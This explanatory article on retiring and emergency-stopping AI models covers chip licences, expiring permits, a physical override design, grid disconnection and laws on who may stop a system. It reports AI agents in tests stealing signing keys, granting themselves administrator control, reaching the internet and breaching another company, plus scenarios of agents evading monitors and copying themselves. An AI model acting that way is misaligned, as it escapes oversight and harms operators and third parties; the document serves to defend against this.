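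In 2024 Petrie thought that the firmware version could be ready within a year, because Nvidia's H100 chip already appeared to have the necessary security features. But it would be vulnerable to physical attacks, and if one firmware release were flawed, owners could bypass the check indefinitely by never updating it. His 2025 design is much harder to attack because it spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the operations they control. He estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The design is for future chips, though, and would not affect the many already in use.

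Both designs switch a whole chip on or off, so they are poorly suited to an end date that applies to one model version. If the invented developer's chip licences lapsed on day 180, the fallback would stop along with the old model. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, might be more selective. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, introduces the idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines options including a separate "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure, along with guarantees about the work a chip does. A rule against one model version would still need a reliable way to recognise it. A digital fingerprint of the weights would identify an exact copy, but even slight further training would change the fingerprint.

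Licences that unlock chip functions are already sold commercially, and O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to activate certain processor features. For AI chips, US policy in 2026 is mostly about location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and will verify the identity and location of chips at some overseas cloud providers. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It is not yet law, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

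The act won't let anyone switch off a smuggled chip, even if it passes. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he now plans to introduce a bill next year requiring advanced chips to verify an operating licence. Chip licensing could eventually support an end date, but the hypothetical developer can't rely on it for a model released today.

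### A timer on the power supply

People in online discussions of AI safety have proposed a cruder option, a dead-switch on the power supply. A mechanical timer cuts the electricity to a group of GPUs if nobody resets it within, say, a week. Supporters argue that it works even if nobody detects a threat. They also think companies would accept it fairly easily, because a company that trusts its model doesn't expect the switch to trigger.

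Critics object that the timer works only where someone has installed it, a serious limit that permits also have. One supporter replies that cutting off 60% of a model's GPUs would immediately make the model less intelligent, but this is mostly wrong for a service that runs many separate instances. The remaining instances would have the same weights and abilities, and customers would just wait longer.

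Another objection is that whoever resets the timer gains power over the system, and could threaten an advanced AI with shutdown to make it do what they want. Requiring several people to agree on each reset makes this harder. Critics also worry that the switch could create a false sense of security, and that a superintelligent system would find a way around it. Supporters largely concede the last point and defend the timer for earlier, weaker systems, which seems reasonable.

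In the invented case, the bigger problem is that a timer people can always reset has no end date. It would stop the model if the whole staff disappeared, but not if employees reset it out of habit on day 181. It would also cut power to the fallback if both models shared a power supply. These problems make the timer a poor way to retire one version of a model, though it is a decent backup against losing control of a building.

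### A seven-day permit for the invented case

The developer could combine encrypted weights with renewable permits. Each server in the two data centres would have a small secured processor (the "controller") that releases the decryption key only while it has a valid permit. This arrangement is inferred from the licensing designs, and its parts would need to be tested together.

Once a day, each controller generates a nonce and sends it to three signing devices kept in different buildings. At least two must sign before the permit is valid, so one stolen key isn't enough to forge a permit and one broken device doesn't stop the service. On day $t$, the permit lasts for

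$$\min(7,\; 180 - t)$$

days. A permit issued on day 100 runs until day 107, and one issued on day 177 lasts three days. From day 180 the devices sign nothing for this version unless the reviewers have approved an extension. The engineers who run the service can't change the date themselves.

Because the controllers renew daily, a site that loses its connection normally has at least six days of permission left. Staff can use that time to repair the link or carry requests and permits back and forth on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows for delivering chip licences on physical media. The fallback model needs its own permits and a separate set of signing devices, or a failure of the signers could stop both models at once.

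When a permit expires, the controller blocks new requests, ends the instances, and erases the key and the decrypted weights from memory. The developer knows when the final permit will expire, so it can stop accepting long agent tasks a day or two earlier and let the existing ones finish. A server needs a new permit whenever it restarts, and it can't get one after day 180.

Controllers like this would have to be more secure than much of today's hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing secure processing environments have known vulnerabilities and weren't designed to resist an owner with unsupervised physical access. The risk is lower for chips in the developer's own guarded buildings than for chips sold to strangers, but an employee alone in a server room could still be a threat.

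The permit also protects only the encrypted copies. If a researcher saves the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk on day 60, anyone with that disk can still run the model after day 180 on rented GPUs that don't check for a permit. The developer should allow decryption only inside the controllers, including during testing, and treat any unencrypted copy as a security incident as soon as someone finds it.

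## Building the physical override

Waiting for a seven-day permit to expire is too slow in an emergency, so the override has to stop the hypothetical model within seconds or minutes. The override's designer must choose what to disconnect and where to put the switch, because a switch in the wrong place can leave every chip running.

### What each cut leaves working

A physical override can stop AI chips at once by opening a switch between the backup batteries and the server racks. Power from the grid usually passes through a transfer switch, which can change over to diesel generators, and then through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load until the generators start. Opening a switch on the grid side of the UPS stops very little, because the backup equipment keeps supplying the racks.

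| What people cut | What stops | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Very little, as long as the backup works | Chips, network and storage |
| All power to the building, including backup | Everything in the building | Other sites; the weights also stay on the disks |
| Power to the model's racks | Every instance on those racks | Storage, cooling and other services in the building |
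| Network links | New requests, and anything the model sends out | The instances, and customers' agent programs |
| Access to stored weights | Loading of new instances | Instances that already have the weights in memory |

A network cut works however much backup power a site has. It also preserves the contents of the chips' memory, which investigators may want. But data centres usually have several fibre routes, and many have a separate connection, sometimes over the mobile network, that engineers use to repair equipment when the main links fail. The override has to disconnect all of them. An agent with access to other machines in the building could still delete logs or damage files, so the override has to cut internal links too.

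*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists chip kill-switches and limits on the links between chips among the controls a data centre could install. It rates controls at the data-centre level as technically ready but gives mechanisms built into the chips its lowest rating. Cutting the links between chips would stop a model that is too big for one chip's memory, because the chips couldn't exchange the data they need to produce an answer.

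An override should also cut power to the chips first and leave the cooling on until they are no longer hot. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) records an outage in which a UPS failed and took 1.2 megawatts offline, along with all the chillers and water pumps. Some computers still had power, so the room overheated and staff began shutting them down to reduce the load.

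### How machine builders classify stops

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. According to *Stop Category*, a guide by the manufacturer wenglor, a category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors. On a circular saw, this would leave the blade spinning until it slowed down by itself. In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its power to reach a safe state, for example by braking the blade, and then loses power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, as on a paused treadmill. Wenglor warns against using category 2 when there is danger. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same three categories in the American standard, NFPA 79.

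A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, it allows only categories 0 and 1, chosen by risk assessment. The button has to be easy to operate, and red on a yellow background where practicable. It must latch mechanically and have "direct opening action", so pressing it forces the electrical contacts apart even if they have stuck together. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand where it was triggered. Resetting must allow a restart without causing one.

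Both standards cover machinery, so applying them to a data centre is an inference, but most of the principles carry over easily. Control Room, OpenAI's central stop for research jobs, would be a category 2 stop, since the model stops producing output but the machines stay on. That is enough for an ordinary pause, but a physical override has to end with the power off, because while the machine is powered, the stop is only as reliable as the software enforcing it.

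The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* adds that an emergency stop is a backup, not a primary way of reducing risk. A factory still has to keep the guard on a saw that has a stop button nearby, and the developer still has to test a model thoroughly before releasing it, even if staff can cut its power.

### When to cut at once

Suppose a clinic's agent is moving appointments to a new calendar when someone trips the override. The agent has deleted the old entries but not yet written the new ones. A category 0 stop would leave the clinic without a record of that afternoon's appointments, while a category 1 stop might give the agent time to finish. But that extra time would also let an agent that is stealing from a bank send more payments.

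A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let $h$ be the expected cost of the danger for each minute the model stays on, $w$ the number of minutes needed to finish tasks safely, and $c$ the damage that finishing them would avoid. Waiting makes sense only if

$$h \times w < c.$$

If 2,000 tasks are under way and each would cost \$50 to repair, $c$ is \$100,000. A five-minute wait is then worthwhile only if the danger costs less than \$20,000 a minute. That is probably true of a model that has begun to give slightly worse answers, which staff can retire through the ordinary software, but not of a model that is breaking into hospital systems.

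In an emergency, nobody will know $h$, and the people at the button shouldn't have to estimate it. The designer can make most of the decision in advance by having the override cut the network before the power. Almost all the harm a model can do reaches the world through its network links, so the override should disconnect those immediately, like a category 0 stop. It can cut the power after a short, fixed delay, like a category 1 stop, so that the storage system has time to finish writing logs. A hardware timer has to end the delay, or the model's servers could extend it indefinitely.

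Cutting the links immediately stops the clinic's agent before it can finish. Whether it stops in a safe state depends on the program that carries out its actions on the clinic's own server. That program should keep the old entries until it has written the new ones, and do nothing further if the model stops responding. The developer can require this of customers whose agents move money or change important records.

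### The emergency power-off button

Many data centres already have an emergency power-off (EPO) button that cuts all their power. TechTarget's *emergency power off EPO button* describes it as shutting down everything from one place, including the UPS, batteries and generators. It is for fires, floods, electrocution and similar emergencies, when live equipment could endanger rescuers. The server room described in UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* has a button with a protective cover at each exit door, and pressing any one cuts power to every circuit in the room. The university asks people to look for staff in the hallway first and to press the button themselves if nobody is there.

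The button usually operates a low-voltage control circuit rather than carrying the room's full current. This circuit trips the large breakers feeding the room, while another signal shuts down the UPS so that its batteries don't take over. There are two common ways to trip a breaker. With a shunt trip, the control circuit sends current to a coil that opens the breaker, so a broken wire disables the button without anyone noticing. An undervoltage release holds the breaker closed only while it receives current, so a broken wire cuts the power. This is the same choice as the one between Sterritt's weak and strong apoptosis, and the safer option can cause false stops.

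False stops are a serious problem for EPO buttons. On 29 August 2021 the control centre for New York's subway lost power. NANOG's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (2021), a thread on a mailing list for network operators, quotes the investigators' conclusion that someone had most likely pressed the EPO button by hand. The button had no protective cover, even when the investigators arrived. In a reply, Huff recalls a school visit to an insurance company's data centre about 25 years earlier, when an operator standing between the children and the mainframe to protect it leaned back and hit the EPO button.

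People also mistake the button for a door release. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) notes that the US electrical code has allowed data centres to put the button outside the computer room since 2011, although older installations remain. Putting an AI override outside the room would also let staff reach it even if someone had taken control of the electronic locks on the server-room doors.

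A cover prevents accidental presses but doesn't stop someone who means to press the button. *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) reports that in April 2007 a disgruntled technician pressed the emergency power-off button at the data centre that controls California's electrical grid. The FBI called it sabotage. It happened late on a Sunday, and officials said that during business hours the shutdown could have disrupted power across the western United States.

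An EPO system would stop the fallback along with the invented model. Staff know this and may hesitate for several minutes before pressing a button that does so much damage, which is a good reason to build a narrower override and keep the EPO system for fires. The investigators in New York also recommended keeping the monitoring of electrical equipment active. An override needs this monitoring too, so that staff can see whether the racks have lost power.

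### Why unplugging the building may not work

When people talk about pulling the plug, they usually mean cutting a data centre off from the grid. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, but their summary doesn't name the events. Several disturbances in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, fit the description. PJM, the region's grid operator, records that about 1,500 megawatts of demand suddenly switched to backup power on 10 July 2024 and again on 17 February 2025.

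In 2024, a fault on a power line caused a series of brief voltage drops, and data centres disconnected from the grid without anyone ordering it. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review* that the data centres had responded to the drops by switching to their backup systems. According to Power Magazine, most of the lasting loss of load, about 1,260 megawatts, came with the third drop. That load stayed off the grid for hours. Some sites count voltage disturbances, and after three within a minute they typically switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand.

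An even larger transfer followed on 22 July 2026, when part of a power line pulled loose from its fitting at 7:56 in the morning. Dominion Energy's preliminary findings, which accompany *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), suggest that badly tightened bolts caused the fitting to overheat. Data centres began leaving the grid as the line's protective equipment tried to restore the connection. Their departure raised the voltage for the remaining customers, which caused a second group to disconnect about a minute later. In all, about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power, and the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

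Backup power can last much longer than that. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing Virginia's environmental regulator, describes a substation fire in 2025 that left data centres on backup power for several days. Officials also sometimes ask data centres to leave the grid. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave in July 2026 so that residents could run their air conditioning.

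A utility can't cut power to a data centre that generates its own electricity. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. These sites also have backup power. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

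Disconnecting many sites at once could also harm other people. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator considers its system at risk of failure if it suddenly loses more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand. Fifty-three data centres using 50 megawatts each would exceed that. PJM's grid survived a larger loss in July without significant reliability problems, but it was supplying about 100,000 megawatts at the time. The risk is minor for the two sites in the invented case, but it would be a major concern in any plan to shut down a whole region's data centres.

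### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues place grid disconnection last in a sequence of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's activity | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it does, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
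| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect it from the network | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private firms have to act, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
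| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

According to the paper, the first two rungs are already under strain. Agents in tests have shown signs that they may be able to evade monitoring, and some have acquired and used credentials that their operators didn't know about.

Later rungs fail in the paper's scenario of the licensed model on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and takes payments disguised as consulting fees. It also creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what to cancel. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system. Officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside if civilisation were threatened, but in this case they would probably have to go to court.

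Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and that a court order could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. They also criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

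The paper uses an invented scenario to diagnose US authority, and it doesn't estimate how likely any rung is to fail. However, what happened in Virginia strongly supports its point about backup power. The practical lesson for a developer is to prepare rungs 2 to 4 before release, while it still controls the machines and everyone involved is willing. An escaped system would need few chips, so it could run at smaller, more numerous sites that are harder to find than the developer's own.

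A fast override could interrupt an attempt to copy a model, because copying takes time. By Barnett's figure, the weights of a top open model take up about a terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Sending them would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or 80 seconds at 100. An override that acts in half a minute could interrupt either transfer if someone noticed it in time, but a court order would be too slow. The developer could stretch the transfer to more than two hours by limiting the outgoing connection to one gigabit a second. That would probably be enough for a text service, because written answers take up very little data.

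### What a local stop can't reach

The override has to stop both of the hypothetical developer's sites together. Stopping only one might barely affect the service, because customers would reach the same model at the other. If the developer also sold the model through a cloud company, it would need a similar override in that company's buildings, or at least a contract for the company's staff to operate one.

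Stopping copies outside these buildings requires different methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes four kinds of emergency measure, the first of which is to identify the hardware running the system, for example by tracing its internet address. Watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) and tools that detect AI-written text might help. But according to the paper, finding a rogue system could be effectively impossible if it has spread to home computers or a network of hacked machines.

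A second measure limits the spread by making it harder for an AI to rent computers, open financial accounts or find work online. Cloud providers and banks could check that their customers are real people, and security teams could look for weaknesses in advance. This would have helped only partly in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, because the agent used the verified account of the firm that ran it.

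For a system that has spread widely, the paper's last resorts include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics across an area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyber weapons. The paper proposes these only as subjects for research and doubts that such a shutdown is technically feasible. These measures would also do enormous harm. Cutting power to a city would stop its water pumps as well as its computers, and many of the data centres would keep running on their generators.

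The remaining measure is to put circuit breakers on the systems an AI might disrupt, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that one failure doesn't set off others. Only this measure of the four deals with actions already under way. For example, if a bank holds unusually large payments for an hour, it can still cancel one that the hypothetical model sent before the override tripped.

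The weights on each site's disks also survive a power cut, but under the permit scheme a server would need a new permit to load them again.

### An override for the two data centres

In the invented case, the model's servers at each of the two sites would be in a locked room with their own power supply and network links. The fallback would run in another room with separate power and network links, so it could take over when the override trips. Each site would have a red button outside the server room, under a clear cover with an alarm, and a second button in the control room. Pressing any of the four buttons would start the same sequence at both sites.

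The target times below are assumptions that don't come from any published standard or test. The developer would have to check them against its own equipment.

| Step | Target time after the button (assumed) |
|---|---|
| Switches disconnect the model's room from the internet, the rest of the building and the stored weights | 1 second |
| The other site receives the signal and disconnects its own room | 5 seconds |
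| Servers at the first site finish writing logs, and a hardware timer cuts the power to their racks | 30 seconds |
| A second timer cuts the power to the racks at the other site | 35 seconds |
| Separate meters confirm that no current is flowing, and someone at each site checks the racks | 2 minutes |
| The cooling in each room returns to its normal controls | 15 minutes |

The breakers that feed the racks would sit between the UPS and the racks, so opening them would stop the model even if the batteries and generators were still running. They would use undervoltage releases, which open the breakers when the control voltage drops, so a fault in the control circuit would stop the model rather than disable the override. No part of the shutdown sequence would use the servers that run the model or the network that manages the building.

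Losing the signal between the sites should trigger an alarm rather than a stop, because otherwise a digger that cut the cable would shut down both sites. Staff should then be ready to telephone the other site and have someone there press the button. A target of three minutes for this is also an assumption, and meeting it requires people at both sites at all hours.

If staff see that the model has taken over other machines in the building, they can also press the site's emergency power-off (EPO) button. The site would lose its fallback, but 30 seconds is a long time to leave a hostile program among machines it already controls.

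After a stop, someone would have to release the latched button by hand where it was pressed. The racks would stay off until staff at each site closed the breakers, and a mechanical lock would prevent anyone from closing them remotely. Before closing them, staff should check that no one has connected a new cable to the room or moved a server out of it, since the override works only on equipment attached to its switches.

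## Deciding who may stop, extend and restart

The override's red buttons are useful only if the people near them know they are allowed to press them. The hypothetical developer also has to decide who may extend the end date and who may restart the model after a stop. No single person or set of credentials should have all three powers.

### Why the powers should be separate

It makes sense to let many people stop the model, but to require several people to agree before it runs past its end date or starts again. An unnecessary stop moves customers to the fallback for a few hours or days, while an unjustified extension or restart leaves a dangerous model running.

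Separation also keeps people from judging their own decisions. Suppose the head of product held all three powers and approved an extension on day 150. If an engineer tripped the override on day 185, the head of product could restart the model within the hour, which would restore revenue and avoid an awkward discussion of whether the extension was a mistake.

Stolen credentials are another reason. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face describes how its agents took the signing key of Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages. With that key they could forge an administrator's credentials at any time. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the key material in Artifactory's storage and made themselves administrators again. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.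 If one such key could both extend an end date and reset an override, a thief could undo either layer. The invented developer should use separate accounts for the three powers, and restarting should also require something nobody can copy over a network, such as metal keys to the breaker locks.

### The July breach

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

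The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt service. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

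Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented this, because the agents later used a different vulnerability. The restart on 7 July looks like the more serious mistake. The repairs closed specific holes in Artifactory, but the incident response leaders had not understood why the message board mattered, and agents soon built a new one out of folder names. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

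Hugging Face could see an intruder but not where it came from, while OpenAI had misbehaving agents and no known victim. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, about five and a half hours after a new alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests, still unaware of its connection to the intrusion. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it already had.

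Hugging Face could defend its own servers without identifying the attacker, but it couldn't stop the agents at their source. The hypothetical developer should therefore publish an emergency contact that outsiders can reach at any hour, and treat a credible report from a victim like an alarm from its own monitors.

Stopping the agents everywhere took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then decided separately whether each research job could resume. Some jobs restarted under new controls, and a significant number involving its upcoming model, Astra, were still on hold on 18 August. This restart was much better than the one on 7 July, when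 the same kind of testing resumed after a two-day repair.

### The June order

The government issued its order to Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 lacked some safeguards and was available only to a small group that included cyber-defenders. Perez explains that the Commerce Department used an unpublished export-control directive and didn't state the directive's legal basis.

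The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by law. The two sides had no agreed body to settle the dispute, so the government's view prevailed until the government chose to relax the order.

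An order aimed only at foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees, led to a complete stop because the company couldn't tell which users the order covered. If a developer can sort its users by country, customer or type of task, whoever orders a stop can limit it to some of them.

A full restart required a filter against the demonstrated method. This condition matched the reason for stopping, and it was reasonable and easy to check. But blocking one known method is weak evidence that attackers won't find another, so a restart after a stop like this should include a new search for ways around the safeguards.

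### One person, two people or a machine

Letting either of two people stop the model reduces the risk that nobody acts, while requiring both to agree reduces false stops. Suppose each person would press the button in 90% of real emergencies and has a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake each year. If they act independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Real emergencies that nobody stops | Chance of a false stop in a year | Speed |
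|---|---|---|---|
| One named person decides | 10% | 1% | Depends on reaching that person |
| Either of two people can stop it | 1% | About 2% | As fast as the quicker person |
| Both people must agree | 19% | Less than 0.01% | As slow as the slower person |

If a fallback is ready, an extra false stop every century or so is worth accepting to miss far fewer emergencies. The 1% is optimistic, though, because people who see others doing nothing may also hold back, as the riders at Davis station did, and the same falsified log could deceive both employees. Requiring two people makes more sense for a restart, because delaying one usually costs money rather than reducing safety.

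Machines can react much faster than people. After the July breach, OpenAI expanded a monitoring system in which simple detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text the model processes) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

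This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas the staff on call on 27 June could let the test run without proving anything. But the two periods add up to an hour, which is long enough to send a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection more than four times. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

OpenAI wants to take people out of the most urgent shutdown decisions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the company's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." OpenAI repeated the plan in a letter to two House Democrats on 2 September, according to The Next Web (2026), which noted that the process still involved people. Control Room, announced in November, lets a monitoring system stop a research job, so part of the plan is now in place.

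An automatic stop works only if its monitor detects the problem. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it already knew the details of that attack when it made the claim. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. A shutdown that depended on that monitor alone would never have stopped those 20 attacks in the tests.

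False alarms are the opposite problem. If the invented model handled a million agent tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a million, a rule that shut down everything after any alarm would close the service about once a day. A better rule matches the response to the evidence. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The invented developer could let its monitor suspend single tasks freely, but stop the whole model only when several instances showed signs of the same breach.

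### What other industries and past incidents suggest

Perez argues that stopping requires more than a stop button. Somebody must also decide who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. He distinguishes four kinds of interruption.

| Kind | Example | Who may stop it | Why stopping is difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Anyone present | Bystanders may not act, and pranksters may |
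| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Trained operators, regulators and courts | An abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a leak |
| Networked | Railway | Passengers, drivers and controllers, each in part | Stopping one train endangers others |
| Distributed | AI agents | Developer, user firm and infrastructure operator, each in part | Other parts keep running, and the system may resist |

The invented override partly covers the first three, because anyone can press its button, the network goes off before the power, and both sites have to stop together. It is less suited to the fourth, because customers' agent programs run on servers the developer doesn't control.

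Older industries have also had to provide for workers who see a danger but lack the authority to act. After a refinery fire in Richmond, California, in 2012, the state gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown and gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the right to order one. British railways let a wider range of staff force a stop. An 1898 rule book required guards, gatekeepers and other staff likely to be near an obstruction to carry small explosives that they could clip to the rail as a warning. A driver who set one off had to stop, and then treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also treats uncertainty as a reason to stop.

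Alarms don't help much if people misread them. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. A toxic gas release killed four workers. The responders on 27 June also had accurate information about what the agents were doing but underestimated how serious it was. A prewritten list of events that require a stop would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

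Perez then looked at how often anyone stops harmful AI. He had two AI models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He gave both models fixed instructions, resolved their disagreements by set rules, and excluded incidents where AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Institutions stopped it in most of the other 241. Private organisations did so in 76 cases, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Built-in technical stops accounted for the remaining 32.

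Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had an available means of stopping and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For AI agents, technology was missing more often, in 30 cases compared with five for authority. The invented developer needs both, and can sensibly build the override first and then settle who may use it.

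These figures are a better guide to reported incidents than to how often people stop AI in general, because a stop that prevents harm may never reach the database. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is over, so a case where a shopping centre removed its security robots days after one hit a child counts as having no stop. The two AI models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, he changed five.

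The split between authority and technology is the least certain result. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as lacking a legal remedy, although reliable technical screening of such content isn't feasible either. Someone who gave more weight to the technical difficulty would move many cases from authority to technology. The agent figures are also based on only 35 cases, most of them vehicles and robots. Perez found just two incidents of a system resisting a stop in the whole collection, so the data provide very little evidence about the kind of AI the override is mainly for.

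### What the law requires

Current law seldom requires either a scheduled end date or a physical emergency stop. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. In the United States, no law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

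Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system's provider must build this capability. The organisation using the system must arrange the oversight and, under Article 26, suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But the Act doesn't specify who inside either organisation may order the halt, on what evidence, or what must happen before a restart. It also sets no date by which a model version must stop running.

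According to The Next Web, the European Commission has also been able to require the withdrawal or recall of general-purpose models from the EU market since 2 August 2026. This power is useful for a model with a lasting defect but probably too slow to stop an agent in the middle of an attack.

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. His draft of 13 July would cover companies that earn at least \$500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than \$100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a serious incident had occurred.

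The draft counts four kinds of event as serious incidents:

- interference with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes \$100 million in damage
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor
- loss of control, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions

The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The July breach began in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply, even though the damage was on another company's servers.

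A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Inspectors would then verify its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to \$20 million a day.

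The draft has no end date for a model and no rule for restarting one. An order wouldn't expire by itself, and the company wouldn't know what evidence it would need to get the order lifted. The draft also calls for a technical capability but doesn't require it to be physical, so a software stop such as Control Room might be enough.

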